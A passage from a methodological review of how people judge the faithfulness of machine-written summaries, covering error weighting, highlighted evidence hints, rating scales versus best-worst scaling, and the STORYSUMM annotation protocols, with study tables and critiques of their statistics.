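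The difficulty is deciding on the weights. Krishna and colleagues mention two possible sources. In medicine, evaluators could give priority to statements about the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. More generally, they could use Pyramid, an older method in which a piece of information counts as more important if more human-written summaries of the same document include it. Pyramid requires several human summaries per document, and it measures how much a fact deserves to be mentioned, not how much damage a mistake about it would do. Krishna and colleagues doubt that any single set of weights would work across subjects, partly because importance depends on the reader. For example, a historian of medicine might care a great deal about the year of the trial.

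A person rating a whole summary can take importance into account without any formula. They might give the summary with the wrong date a 5 and the one that reverses the result a 1. Another rater, who reads "correctness" as the amount of correct text, might give both a 4. Some of the disagreement in whole-summary ratings may therefore be about how much an error matters, not whether it is there. Clause-by-clause judgements remove that disagreement only because annotators don't judge how much each error matters.

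## Highlighting source passages as hints

Before annotators can judge a clause, they have to find the part of the source document that bears on it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this search as the slowest part of the work. When annotators judge clause by clause, a 20-clause summary of a 5,200-word story can require 20 separate searches. Some annotation tools therefore offer hints by highlighting passages that might contain the evidence. Either a program or another person can choose these passages.

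### Highlights in short news articles

Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos (2019) made an early case for highlighting in *HighRES*. For each of 50 BBC articles, they asked ten crowdworkers to mark up to 30 words they considered important. They combined the marks into a heat map, with darker colours for words that more workers had marked. Three people then rated each summary from 1 to 100 on whether it contained all the important information and whether it contained only important information. For comparison, they also collected ratings made without the heat map.

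They measured agreement by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), so lower values mean closer agreement. TConvS2S and PTGen are summarisation models of the time.

| Summaries by | Rating | Mean, plain article | Mean, heat map | Variation, plain article | Variation, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TConvS2S | Only important information | 52.6 | 57.4 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
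| TConvS2S | All important information | 41.0 | 50.0 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| PTGen | Only important information | 48.6 | 50.9 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PTGen | All important information | 39.2 | 44.4 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Journalists | Only important information | 66.0 | 67.9 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Journalists | All important information | 52.5 | 56.8 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The evidence that highlights improve agreement is weak. Hardy and colleagues concluded that they do because the coefficient of variation fell in four of the six rows. But the mean rose in every row, and a higher mean lowers the coefficient even if the raters disagree as much as before. Multiplying each coefficient by its mean gives a rough standard deviation, which was higher with the heat map in five of the six rows.

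The heat map showed what a good summary of the article should cover, and it was the same for every summary. To judge faithfulness, a rater instead needs to see the passage about the particular clause being checked, even if nobody marked that passage as important.

### How SuperPAL finds passages

Krishna and colleagues wanted separate hints for each clause, in documents several times longer than a news article. To choose a method, they took 125 clauses from human-written summaries of the SQuALITY stories and marked the story sentences that best supported each one. They then tested how often eight programs ranked the right sentence near the top.

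SuperPAL, which came from *Summary-Source Proposition-level Alignment* (2020), performed best. It ranked the right sentence in its top three 61% of the time, in its top five 68% and in its top ten 77%. A fact-checking model called MultiVerS came second, with 47% for the top three, and simple word overlap reached 31%.

According to *Controlled Text Reduction* (2022), SuperPAL extracts short propositions from the summary and the document and uses a trained classifier to identify which ones match. This lets it link passages that share few words. For example, it correctly matched a summary's statement about an organisation's "civil lawsuits against hate groups" with a sentence about its legal fights against the Ku Klux Klan.

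Krishna and colleagues discarded matches that SuperPAL scored below 0.3 and showed annotators at most five. SuperPAL ranked the best evidence in its top five for 68% of the clauses in this test, so the hints left it out for about a third of them, or more if the score filter removed some correct matches. People had written these clauses from the story, so the story did contain evidence for them.

### The hint experiment

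Krishna and colleagues tested whether hints help people catch errors by planting errors, as they had in their screening test. They altered 50 clauses from human-written SQuALITY summaries and edited the surrounding text to keep each summary consistent. They mixed these with 50 unaltered clauses. Annotators judged the clauses with no hints, with SuperPAL's hints, or with passages the researchers had picked by hand. No annotator saw the same summary under two conditions.

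| Measure | No hints | SuperPAL's hints | Hand-picked hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Median seconds per clause | 41.4 | 48.2 | 40.4 |
| Median seconds per clause, first five clauses | 115.6 | 84.6 | 60.4 |

Accuracy was nearly the same in all three conditions. With only 100 clauses, each figure has a margin of error of roughly five points, so hints could still modestly raise or lower accuracy. Agreement was lower with hints. If half the verdicts are "supported", a kappa of 0.71 means two annotators disagree on about 14% of clauses, and a kappa of 0.64 means they disagree on 18%. That difference is also small for a test of this size, but it is no evidence that hints make annotators agree more.

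The one clear benefit of hints was a faster start. On the first five clauses of a summary, SuperPAL's hints saved about 31 seconds per clause and hand-picked hints about 55. Over the whole summary, however, annotators with SuperPAL's hints took longer than those with none. Krishna and colleagues attribute this to annotators learning the story. After judging the first fifth of a summary, annotators knew the story well and worked much faster, with or without hints. An annotator who remembers where a scene occurs can go straight to it, while looking through several highlights, some of them irrelevant, takes time.

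Better software would not have changed the result much, because even the hand-picked passages saved only one second per clause overall. They saved a lot of time at the start, though, so hints are probably more useful when annotators judge only a few clauses about each document. With a one-sentence news summary, for example, annotators never get to know the document well. But news articles are also short, so hints would save less searching.

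Hints were probably more useful for checking the experiment's altered clauses than they would be for checking real summaries. If someone changes "Retief punches Lemuel" to "Retief does not punch Lemuel", the altered clause still resembles the sentence that disproves it, so a program that looks for similar passages can find that sentence. If a model invents an event, the story may contain no such sentence. The reported accuracy also combines altered and unaltered clauses, so hints could have helped annotators accept correct clauses while making them miss more errors, without changing the total.

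### What the annotators said

Krishna and colleagues also questioned five of the freelancers who had checked model-written summaries with SuperPAL's hints. Four said the hints were sometimes useful, and one said they were useful without qualification. Three said the highlights alone would not have been enough to make a judgement, and two said they sometimes were enough for SQuALITY.

The hints worked best when the model had copied a sentence almost word for word, and less well for heavily reworded clauses and clauses with pronouns, numbers or abbreviations. One annotator said that the hints and the summary often mixed up similar objects from different parts of the source. Another pointed out that even a relevant passage might omit a character's name, so a reader who saw only the highlight couldn't tell who was acting. Hints for the PubMed articles were worse than those for the stories, partly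 because the articles also described other researchers' work.

Several answers suggest that the hints were least useful on the summaries with the most errors. One annotator said, "With summaries that had poor correctness, the hints were often a mess". On better summaries, the same person often remembered that a statement was correct and used the hint to find the place or refresh their memory. Four of the five annotators also used keyword searches, and the fifth did so for PubMed. They searched for names, distinctive words and synonyms, particularly when the highlighted passages didn't support the clause.

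### Confirming a clause and ruling it out

These difficulties arise because the two verdicts can require different amounts of reading. One passage can be enough to confirm a clause, or to refute it if nothing later in the document overrides that passage. But to establish that the source never mentions a claim, such as the one about Potter's team and the Embassy, a reader has to search the whole document, however well a program chooses the highlights.

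An annotator who trusted the hints completely would make many mistakes. Take a 20-clause summary with 18 supported clauses and two that have no basis in the source. Suppose that the annotator sees five hints per clause and rejects every clause that they don't support. If the best evidence is missing for 32% of supported clauses, as in the SuperPAL test, the annotator will wrongly reject about six of the 18, along with the two that deserve it. Under the mean rule, the summary scores about 60 instead of 90. (The real number of wrong rejections would be somewhat lower, because a clause may have support in more than one place.)

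Hints can also lead annotators to accept a false claim. A highlighted passage in which Retief knocks out Lemuel has the same names and kind of event as the clause "Lemuel knocks down Retief", so someone reading quickly might take it as confirmation. In other cases, a highlighted sentence supports the clause, but an unhighlighted sentence later in the document corrects it.

Krishna and colleagues warned annotators about this in their instructions, writing "Do not make a judgment solely based on these hints", and told them to skim the document or search for keywords if the hints didn't help. After the experiment, they recommended that annotators read the whole source document. This loses some of the time that hints are supposed to save, but several of the freelancers had decided it was necessary anyway. One had tried skimming and found it easier to read the document from beginning to end.

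### Do highlights make people miss errors?

Two more recent experiments report results for correct and incorrect material separately. Neither used summaries, but in both, people had to check a model's text against a source.

In *HoT* (2025), 63 students each checked ten answers to maths or reading questions, with up to two minutes per answer. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw plain answers, and others saw answers in which the model had highlighted the facts it took from the question.

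In *eTracer*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to decide which sentences of an AI-written response they would include unchanged, given its source documents. Participants worked under three conditions: no highlights, supporting sentences in green, or supporting sentences in green and contradicting ones in red. Human annotators chose all the highlighted sentences, so a program's mistakes couldn't affect the result. The right decision was to include a sentence if the documents only supported it, and to leave it out if any document also contradicted it.

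| Study | Highlights | Correct material accepted | Faulty material rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HoT* | None | 79% | 72% | 62 seconds per answer |
| *HoT* | Facts used by the model | 84% | 55% | 47 seconds per answer |
| Chu and colleagues | None | 73% | 28% | 114 seconds per response |
| Chu and colleagues | Supporting sentences | 78% | 23% | 91 seconds per response |
| Chu and colleagues | Supporting and contradicting sentences | 86% | 52% | 117 seconds per response |

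In *HoT*, students who saw highlights were about a quarter faster, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students who didn't see them. Scores varied widely within each group. If the published spreads measure variation between students, the small improvement in judging correct answers could easily be due to chance, but the larger decline in judging wrong answers probably isn't.

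With the percentages in the table, highlights raise total accuracy only if more than about 75% of the answers are correct. Good summarisers are well above that level. If 95% of answers are correct, highlights raise total accuracy from 78% to 83%, even though people miss far more of the errors. A researcher who looked only at total accuracy would conclude that the highlights had improved the annotation.

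The results from Chu and colleagues are less clear on whether supporting highlights do harm. The fall from 28% to 23% was not statistically significant, and they had designed the study to detect only large effects. Supporting highlights did make people faster, but no better at noticing contradictions. When participants also saw the contradicting sentences, they did much better, but they still missed almost half of the conflicts and no longer saved time. Chu and colleagues attribute the extra time to closer reading of the conflicting evidence.

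Red highlights would be harder to provide for ordinary faithfulness checks. In this experiment, people had already identified the contradictions, and annotators had written most of those in the underlying dataset. An annotation tool would need a program to find contradictions. An invented statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts would have no passage to highlight in red.

Other studies of ways to present evidence also report faster checking, but they provide less evidence about missed errors. *PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that highlights evidence on web pages. It reduced average checking time from 73 to 67 seconds, but people took 76 or 77 seconds to check incorrect answers with or without it. One would expect this if highlights mainly help people confirm correct answers faster. In *HANSEL* (2026), an interactive display of the evidence helped people reach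 correct verdicts faster when they checked the answers of AI agents that browse the web. The timing analysis covers only the 88 trials that ended in a correct verdict, so it can't show whether the display also led people to make hasty mistakes.

*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compared two ways of presenting evidence for a claim. Participants successfully verified 94% of claims when they saw sentences one at a time in ranked order, and 74% when they saw a selected set. They read an average of 2.5 sentences with the ranking and 3.9 with the set. Order and quantity evidently matter, which may be one reason that showing annotators up to five SuperPAL hints per clause slowed them down. The study had no condition without evidence selection, so it doesn't show whether either format is better than searching the source unaided.

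### Hints in recent annotation tools

Newer annotation tools still use highlighting. Ding and colleagues included it in the tool they used to label 2,044 sentences from summaries of mostly short documents. When an annotator selects a summary sentence, the tool highlights related text in the source. It finds that text using a language model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word influences the model's processing of a new one. Two graduate students with published research on trustworthy AI did the labelling.

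Ding and colleagues' annotators had several safeguards that the freelancers in the hint experiment lacked. Anyone who labelled a sentence unfaithful had to give evidence and reasoning, and a second annotator reviewed each item. Five language models then labelled most of the sentences, and the annotators looked again wherever a model's label differed from theirs, so they could still find an error they had both missed if at least one model flagged it. But Ding and colleagues don't compare the labels with ones made without highlights, so it is unknown how much time the tool saved or whether it changed any verdicts.

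Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, used highlights for a different judgement. A language model listed the key facts in 1,800 conversations, then reviewed its list and rejected 4,759 facts as inessential. Four of the researchers checked the rejected facts with a tool that highlighted the sentences in the conversation closest in meaning to each fact. The tool highlighted at most 25% of the sentences and, in long conversations, at most 2,048 tokens, or about 16% of an average screenplay.

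The reviewers judged whether a fact was important enough to belong in a summary, as the crowdworkers in the BBC study had, not whether a summary was faithful. Similar sentences help show what a fact refers to, but its importance also depends on the rest of the conversation. The reviewers' kappa was 0.60. Zhou and colleagues don't report a comparison without highlights either, so we can't tell from that figure whether the highlights helped.

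Their reviewers also saw the model's reasons for rejecting each fact, so they knew what it had concluded as well as where to look. Experiments on other kinds of annotation have had mixed results on whether such suggestions save time. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts recording details of terrorist attacks from news reports worked 25% faster when they could use a model's answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found no time saving among 410 crowdworkers who labelled themes in conversations, but those who saw suggestions felt more confident and chose labels closer to the model's. Using those labels to grade language models raised the models' scores.

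## Five points, ten points or best and worst: ratings of news summaries

Checking a summary clause by clause takes a long time, with or without highlights, so many researchers ask annotators to judge whole summaries. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) surveyed 58 papers from 2017 to 2019 that introduced a summarisation system and had people evaluate it. The papers contain 95 human studies. Annotators gave graded ratings in 43 of them, chose the better of two summaries in 14, ranked a whole set in nine, picked only the best and worst of a set in nine, and answered yes or no in four. Only eight of the 95 studies asked about faithfulness.

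In a 2022 study, Tang and colleagues tested how consistent people are when they use some of these methods to judge faithfulness. The four models whose summaries they used (BART, PEGASUS, ProphetNet and BERTSUM) are long obsolete, but the results are still useful evidence about annotators.

### The experiment

The summaries covered 100 articles from each of two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail (CNN/DM) and XSum. CNN/DM summaries typically have three sentences, while XSum summaries have only one, which has to compress and reword the article heavily. Models trained on XSum were known for producing summaries with made-up details.

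Tang and colleagues divided each dataset into 20 blocks of five articles, with four summaries per article. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each block, and no worker could judge more than two blocks in the whole study. A block took about 20 minutes and paid $5, so workers had about a minute per summary, including reading the articles. The 350 workers were selected by approval rate, experience and country. Krishna and colleagues later found that workers with good approval records did little better than chance on planted errors.

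The block design came from Steen and Markert, who had many annotators take part to reduce false differences in significance tests. They simulated studies of equally good systems, in which standard tests should find a difference 5% of the time. When the same three people judged everything, the tests found one about 40% of the time, because they treated one person's many judgements as independent. With 60 people, the rate was about 8%.

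Workers judged the summaries in one of four ways:

- On the five-point scale, they rated how factually consistent each summary was with the article. Tang and colleagues labelled the points "very poor", "poor", "barely acceptable", "good" and "very good". These labels don't settle whether one wrong name makes a summary "poor" or still "good".
- On the ten-point scale, they answered the same question with twice as many options.
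- In best-worst scaling, they saw all four summaries of an article and picked the most and the least consistent. If several seemed equally consistent, they had to choose one anyway.
- In the fourth method, which Tang and colleagues call value learning, workers also scored the gap between the best and the worst summary on a three-point scale. The final ranking used a weighted sum, but the paper doesn't give the weights.

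With best-worst scaling, two answers are enough to order five of the six possible pairs among four summaries. If a worker picks A as the best and D as the worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C beat D, which leaves only the order of B and C unknown. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, found that the method gave more reliable results than ratings for the same number of annotations. Their annotators judged how positive or negative words and phrases were, which doesn't require checking anything against a source.

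### Results

Tang and colleagues measured agreement on individual summaries with Krippendorff's alpha, and the consistency of the models' scores with split-half reliability.

| Method | Alpha, CNN/DM | Split-half, CNN/DM | Alpha, XSum | Split-half, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Ten points | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best and worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
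| Best and worst, with gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

At the level of models, best-worst scaling was far more consistent than either rating scale on CNN/DM, while all four methods did about equally well on XSum. Tang and colleagues attribute this to how much the summaries varied in quality. Many CNN/DM summaries got a 4 or a 5, and when a worker gives two summaries a 5, the ratings don't show which is better. Best-worst scaling makes the worker look for a difference. XSum summaries varied more, so ratings could separate them too. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend best-worst scaling when summaries are similarly faithful, and consider ratings a viable option when quality varies.

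The models' average scores fit this explanation.

| Model | CNN/DM, five points | CNN/DM, best and worst | XSum, five points | XSum, best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 4.02 | 3.59 | 3.43 | 3.57 |
| PEGASUS | 3.89 | 3.23 | 3.35 | 3.25 |
| ProphetNet | 3.86 | 3.10 | 3.29 | 3.36 |
| BERTSUM | 3.86 | 3.09 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| Average | 3.91 | 3.25 | 3.22 | 3.25 |

On CNN/DM, BART's lead over PEGASUS was about an eighth of a standard deviation with five-point ratings and about a third with best-worst scaling. Forcing raters to choose apparently revealed a difference that mostly didn't show up in the five-point ratings.

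However, split-half reliability is a weak test with only four models, because one outlier can produce a high correlation by itself. In the five-point averages for XSum, BART scored 3.43, ProphetNet 3.29 and BERTSUM 2.79. If a second group of workers reversed the order of the top three models by swapping BART's and ProphetNet's scores, the two groups' scores would still have a correlation of 0.92. The published 0.93 is therefore good evidence that workers could tell that BERTSUM was worst, but not that they could order the other three.

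The same problem affects the best result for best-worst scaling, a correlation of 0.88. The correlation would also be 0.88 if one group's scores matched the CNN/DM averages in the table and another group reversed the order of the three models behind BART, so the workers may have agreed about little except that BART was best.

Tang and colleagues consider the ranking of models more important than agreement on individual summaries, because most evaluations aim to find the best model. That is reasonable if the study ends with a ranking. But researchers also use human labels to test automatic checkers one summary at a time, and alphas between 0.04 and 0.31 are poor for that purpose. The two goals also require different study designs. Steen and Markert found that a fixed number of judgements ranks models more reliably if each summary gets only one judgement and the study covers more documents.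 But a study designed this way can't measure agreement on individual summaries.

### Five points or ten

Going from a five-point scale to a ten-point scale raised alpha by 0.08 on both datasets and made little difference to split-half reliability, but annotators gave identical answers less often. Tang and colleagues measure this with a "change rate", the share of summaries on which different annotators gave different answers.

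| Method | CNN/DM | XSum | If three workers chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | 88% | 92% | 96% |
| Ten points | 96% | 96% | 99% |
| Best and worst | 75% | 70% | 84% |

The last column is a calculation, not part of the study. For the scales, it assumes that random workers use every point equally often. In best-worst scaling, a random worker rates a given summary best a quarter of the time, worst a quarter of the time, and neither half the time. Three such workers all agree with probability (1/4)³ + (1/4)³ + (1/2)³, or about 16%, so they disagree about 84% of the time.

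Tang and colleagues cite the lower change rate in best-worst scaling as a sign that workers agree more, but much of the difference comes from the number of options. Even workers who answered at random would agree more often with only three possible outcomes. The change rate also counts an 8 and a 9 as a complete disagreement. Alpha can count them as a small one, so it can rise on a longer scale while exact agreement falls.

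It is less clear why ten points would help. Tang and colleagues suggest that a finer scale captures smaller differences and that scores moved towards the extremes, but the published standard deviations don't show a wider spread. On CNN/DM, the average standard deviation was 25% of the scale's range with five points and 24% with ten. On XSum, it was 34% with both. Mostly different people used the two scales, because each worker was limited to two blocks, and Tang and colleagues don't report confidence intervals. The gain of 0.08 could therefore partly reflect which workers did which task.

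In a later experiment by Li and colleagues, the same students used three scales, and longer scales did not make the ratings worse. But the students could give fractional scores such as 3.7 on every scale, so the experiment changed the range of numbers without changing how many values were available. Over all tasks, the students' scores agreed most with those of six language models on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, so ten points may be a poor choice for a study that will use human ratings to test LLM judges.

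Raters can agree closely even on a fine scale. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored the faithfulness of 50 AI-written answers on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and their scores had a correlation of 0.96. Both had experience evaluating such systems, and a correlation ignores any constant difference in strictness, but the gap between 0.96 and the results from Mechanical Turk is too large to attribute to the number of points on the scale.

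### Changes of mind and different parts of the scale

Agreement can be low because people differ from each other or because each person is inconsistent. To check the second possibility, Tang and colleagues asked 43 workers to redo their annotations a week later, without telling them beforehand. Across 860 repeated annotations, a worker's five-point rating changed by an average of 0.92 points.

That is nearly a full step on the scale, and more than the difference between the best and worst models on either dataset. If the second ratings were unrelated to the first, the spread of scores in the study implies that the average change would be roughly 1.1 points on CNN/DM and 1.5 on XSum. Workers were therefore only a little closer to their own earlier ratings than chance would predict. Such changes have little effect on a model's average score, but a large effect on the label for a single summary,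 which is based on three ratings.

The retest shows that ratings are unstable, but Tang and colleagues give no comparable figure for best-worst scaling, so we can't conclude that rankings are more stable. They might be, because a worker whose standards become stricter over a week could rate every summary a point lower and still pick the same best and worst. But if the summaries are nearly equal, the picks could change as easily as the ratings.

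Workers also differed in which part of the scale they used, a problem called scale-region bias. Tang and colleagues measured it by comparing the ranges of scores that two workers gave in the same block. If one worker's scores run from 2 to 4 and another's from 3 to 5, the ranges overlap by 1 point and together span 3, so the overlap is 0.33. The average overlap was 0.67 for CNN/DM and 0.88 for XSum on the five-point scale, and 0.61 and 0.82 on the ten-point scale.

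Tang and colleagues suggest that the varied quality of XSum summaries led workers to use more of the scale, which left less room for personal habits. That is plausible, but the measure depends only on each worker's highest and lowest scores. One terrible summary in a block could extend every worker's range to the bottom of the scale and raise the overlap, even if one worker rated all the other summaries a point higher than another did. Best-worst scaling avoids this problem because workers never assign a score.

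### When a forced choice doesn't help

Steen and Markert reached nearly the opposite conclusion about similar summaries. They also used 100 CNN/DM articles, each with four model-written summaries and one human-written summary. Sixty annotators worked on each task. Annotators either rated summaries on a seven-point scale or ranked all five without ties. They judged coherence in one task and repetition in another, without seeing the articles.

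| Quality judged | Alpha, ratings | Alpha, ranking | Split-half, ratings | Split-half, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Repetition | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Ranking worked better than rating for coherence, but worse for repetition. Most summaries got the top score for repetition, and annotators complained that the summaries were hard to rank because most contained little repetition. Steen and Markert therefore suggest that ratings may be better when many summaries are similar.

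The two findings are compatible if summaries can be similar in different ways. Two CNN/DM summaries that both deserve "good" may still differ in a small detail that a five-point scale misses but a forced choice can reveal. Two summaries with no repetition don't differ in repetition, so forcing a choice between them only adds noise. The better the summaries, the more faithfulness resembles repetition in this respect. If only one of four summaries contains an error, careful annotators should agree on the worst but pick the best more or less at random.

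But people may not break such ties at random. They might prefer the summary that reads better or gives more detail, and would then agree with each other for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. Steen and Markert's annotators rated BART the most coherent by a clear margin, on the same dataset where Tang and colleagues' workers picked it as the most faithful. BART may well have been better at both, but neither study can rule out that good writing influenced the workers' choice.

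### Whether even the best summary is faithful

A ranking also doesn't show how faithful the summaries are overall, which most users of the results want to know. In the table of averages above, the best-worst scores average 3.25 on both datasets because every set of four contains one best and one worst summary, however good or bad the set is. The five-point ratings average 3.91 on CNN/DM and 3.22 on XSum, so workers considered the XSum summaries clearly less faithful, but the best-worst scores don't show this difference. Scoring the gap doesn't solve the problem, since four faithful summaries and four equally wrong ones both have a small gap.

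Ratings do record a level of faithfulness, but their agreement scores can be low when nearly everything is good. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three annotators rated the faithfulness of 100 AI-written answers from 1 to 5. The average was 4.78, and alpha was 0.01. Alpha was low because the ratings varied so little, just as kappa is low when errors are rare. This may also partly explain the alpha of 0.04 for CNN/DM, though an average of 3.91 and a standard deviation of about 1 leave more room for real disagreement.

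Tang and colleagues didn't include a yes-or-no condition, so their study can't show whether one would have worked better than any of the four methods. A binary question gives an absolute answer, but it can also hit a ceiling, where every summary passes. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) describes an AI system that writes reports on patients with rare diseases. Clinicians and language models both evaluated its reports, failing any with invented content, and both passed all 30. Agreement was perfect, but chance-corrected statistics were undefined because every verdict was the same. On a separate 10-point scale for factuality, the evaluators were within two points of each other on only 23 of the 30 reports, so the scale captured differences in judgement that the pass-or-fail question didn't.

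*LOOMSUM* (2026) combined a yes-or-no checklist with a rating from 1 to 5. Three annotators completed the checklist first, then rated summaries of documents containing text and tables. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was lower for analytical statements, such as trends and explanations, than for two other aspects of the summaries. The checklist may have helped by making annotators consider the same points before choosing a number, but the study had no comparison group without it.

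### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent tests of rating against ranking use other kinds of text. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators evaluated translations, which, like summaries, have to preserve the meaning of a source. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two translations without marking errors. The same three people judged each text in all three ways, so differences between annotators can't explain the results as easily as in Tang and colleagues' study.

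For each method, Song and colleagues calculated alpha from which translation came out ahead.

| Languages | One at a time, errors marked | Side by side, errors marked | Side by side, preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Choosing a winner without marking errors improved agreement by 0.02 at most. The larger gain for German came from seeing both translations while still looking for errors. The side-by-side view also made individual translators more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, translators marked it in both translations 27% of the time if they saw them separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. Translators judged style as well as accuracy, so the figures would probably differ somewhat for faithfulness alone.

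*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared pairwise choices with scores based on detailed guides. A language model wrote legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers evaluated them. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order 67% of the time, compared with 54% for their scores, and a choice took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for scoring. But the documents meant to be better were usually longer. After a further test that reversed which document was longer, Yang and colleagues estimated that length was associated with about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better documents. Length may reflect thoroughness in legal work, but a preference for longer summaries would be a serious flaw in a test of faithfulness, because each extra statement could be wrong.

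Some researchers now use ratings for faithfulness and comparisons for overall quality. Annotators in *SCURank* (2026) rated two summaries from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, then said which they preferred overall. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues showed annotators six summaries of a document together, one by a person and five by recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They rated each summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5 and ranked the six only by overall quality.

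Alpha for the faithfulness ratings was between 0.72 and 0.78 on five datasets, far above anything Tang and colleagues obtained. Seeing all the summaries together may have helped, as it did with the translations. Liu and colleagues also selected their annotators strictly. Only 167 of 787 candidates passed a test that compared their ratings with an expert's, and they later excluded any annotator whose scores stopped correlating with the others'. Removing people who disagree raises alpha whether or not they were wrong, so part of the improvement comes from the selection.

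In the separate ratings, annotators also found the human-written summaries more faithful than those of every model, but less coherent than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The overall ranking would not have shown this difference.

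## Several protocols applied to the same short stories

Annotators who agree may all have missed the same error. Researchers need several separate checks of the same summaries to find out how often that happens. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had different groups of people check 96 summaries in different ways, then merged the errors each group found into a larger reference set.

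The summaries cover 32 amateur stories, averaging 767 words, from two Reddit forums. Subbiah and colleagues chose obscure stories so that summaries of them were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Three models summarised each story in a paragraph. Older models, such as Claude 2, wrote 33 of the summaries, and newer ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, wrote the other 63, though all of these models are now dated.

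Every group answered the same basic question, whether the information in the summary is consistent with the story. Subbiah and colleagues told annotators to ignore commentary, such as a closing sentence about the value of friendship.

### Seven ways of checking 33 summaries

Subbiah and colleagues tried most of their protocols only on the 33 summaries by older models, 25 of which are unfaithful according to the final reference set. The published percentages imply the following counts.

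| Annotators | Unit judged | Help from a model | Summaries rejected | Of these, unfaithful in the reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Mechanical Turk workers | Whole summary | None | 1 | Not reported |
| Four Upwork freelancers | Whole summary | None | 12 | 12 |
| Three Upwork freelancers | Each sentence | None | 15 | 15 |
| Three of the researchers | Whole summary | None | 18 | 18 |
| Three Upwork freelancers | Whole summary | Several possible errors, listed by GPT-4 | 22 | 21 |
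| Four Upwork freelancers | Whole summary | A critique written by Claude | 12 | 9 |
| Five Upwork freelancers | Whole summary | One possible error, with GPT-4's arguments for and against | 19 | 16 |

The Mechanical Turk workers judged 97% of the summaries faithful. Krishna and colleagues had already found that such workers performed close to chance at detecting planted errors, and Subbiah and colleagues advise against using them to judge faithfulness.

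Freelancers found slightly more unfaithful summaries when they judged individual sentences (15) than when they judged whole summaries (12). But different freelancers did each task, and the rules for combining their answers also differed. In the sentence protocol, a summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of the three freelancers rejected the same sentence (a majority vote followed by the minimum rule).

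Reading a critique from Claude seems to have made freelancers' judgements less accurate. Four freelancers without help rejected 12 summaries, all of them unfaithful. Four who first read a critique also rejected 12, but only nine of those were unfaithful, the number expected from rejecting 12 of the 33 at random. With so few summaries, luck could explain part of the difference.

### Merging the errors

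Three of the protocols then covered all 96 summaries: freelancers judging sentences, researchers judging summaries, and freelancers using GPT-4's list, which Subbiah and colleagues call the hybrid method. The three researchers first labelled the summaries separately, then discussed every disagreement until they agreed. This took about ten hours.

To build the reference set, Subbiah and colleagues accepted every unfaithful verdict from the sentence protocol and from their own discussions. They also reviewed each error flagged with the hybrid method and discarded those they considered mistaken. The reference set contains 60 unfaithful summaries, compared with the 35 that the freelancers judging sentences had found.

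| Protocol | Fleiss' kappa | Rejected | Real | False | Share of the 60 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, each sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 58% |
| Researchers, whole summary | 0.27 before discussion | 43 | 43 | 0 | 72% |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's list | 0.23 | 65 | 50 | 15 | 83% |

(Subbiah and colleagues describe the freelancers' share as two thirds, but their tables give 35 of 60.)

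The two zeros follow from the merging rule, which counted every verdict from either of the first two groups as correct. The researchers also decided which of the hybrid method's errors were real, so the reference set depends heavily on their judgement.

Only 20 of the 60 summaries failed under all three protocols. Another 12 failed under just one: two with the freelancers judging sentences, four with the researchers and six with the hybrid method. The errors that every group found tended to concern central events, while others were easier to miss. In one story, a man turns down a goddess and his husband then calls her "Karen". The summary attributes both actions to the same man, a mistake found only with the hybrid method.

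The overlap between groups also gives a rough estimate of how many unfaithful summaries were missed. The researchers rejected 24 of the 35 summaries that the freelancers judging sentences had rejected, or 69%. If they found 69% of all unfaithful summaries, the 43 they rejected are out of about 63. The real number is probably higher, because an error that one group finds is likely to be easier for the other group to find too. So some of the 36 summaries counted as faithful probably contain errors.

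Some of the errors in the set are debatable, however. One summary says a man is abducted from his car, and the annotators rejected it because nothing in the story puts him in a car. In *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same summaries and classified most of the unfaithful sentences as subjective, meaning that reasonable readers could disagree about them. A group may have read some of the errors it "missed" and considered them acceptable.

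### Why agreement is not enough

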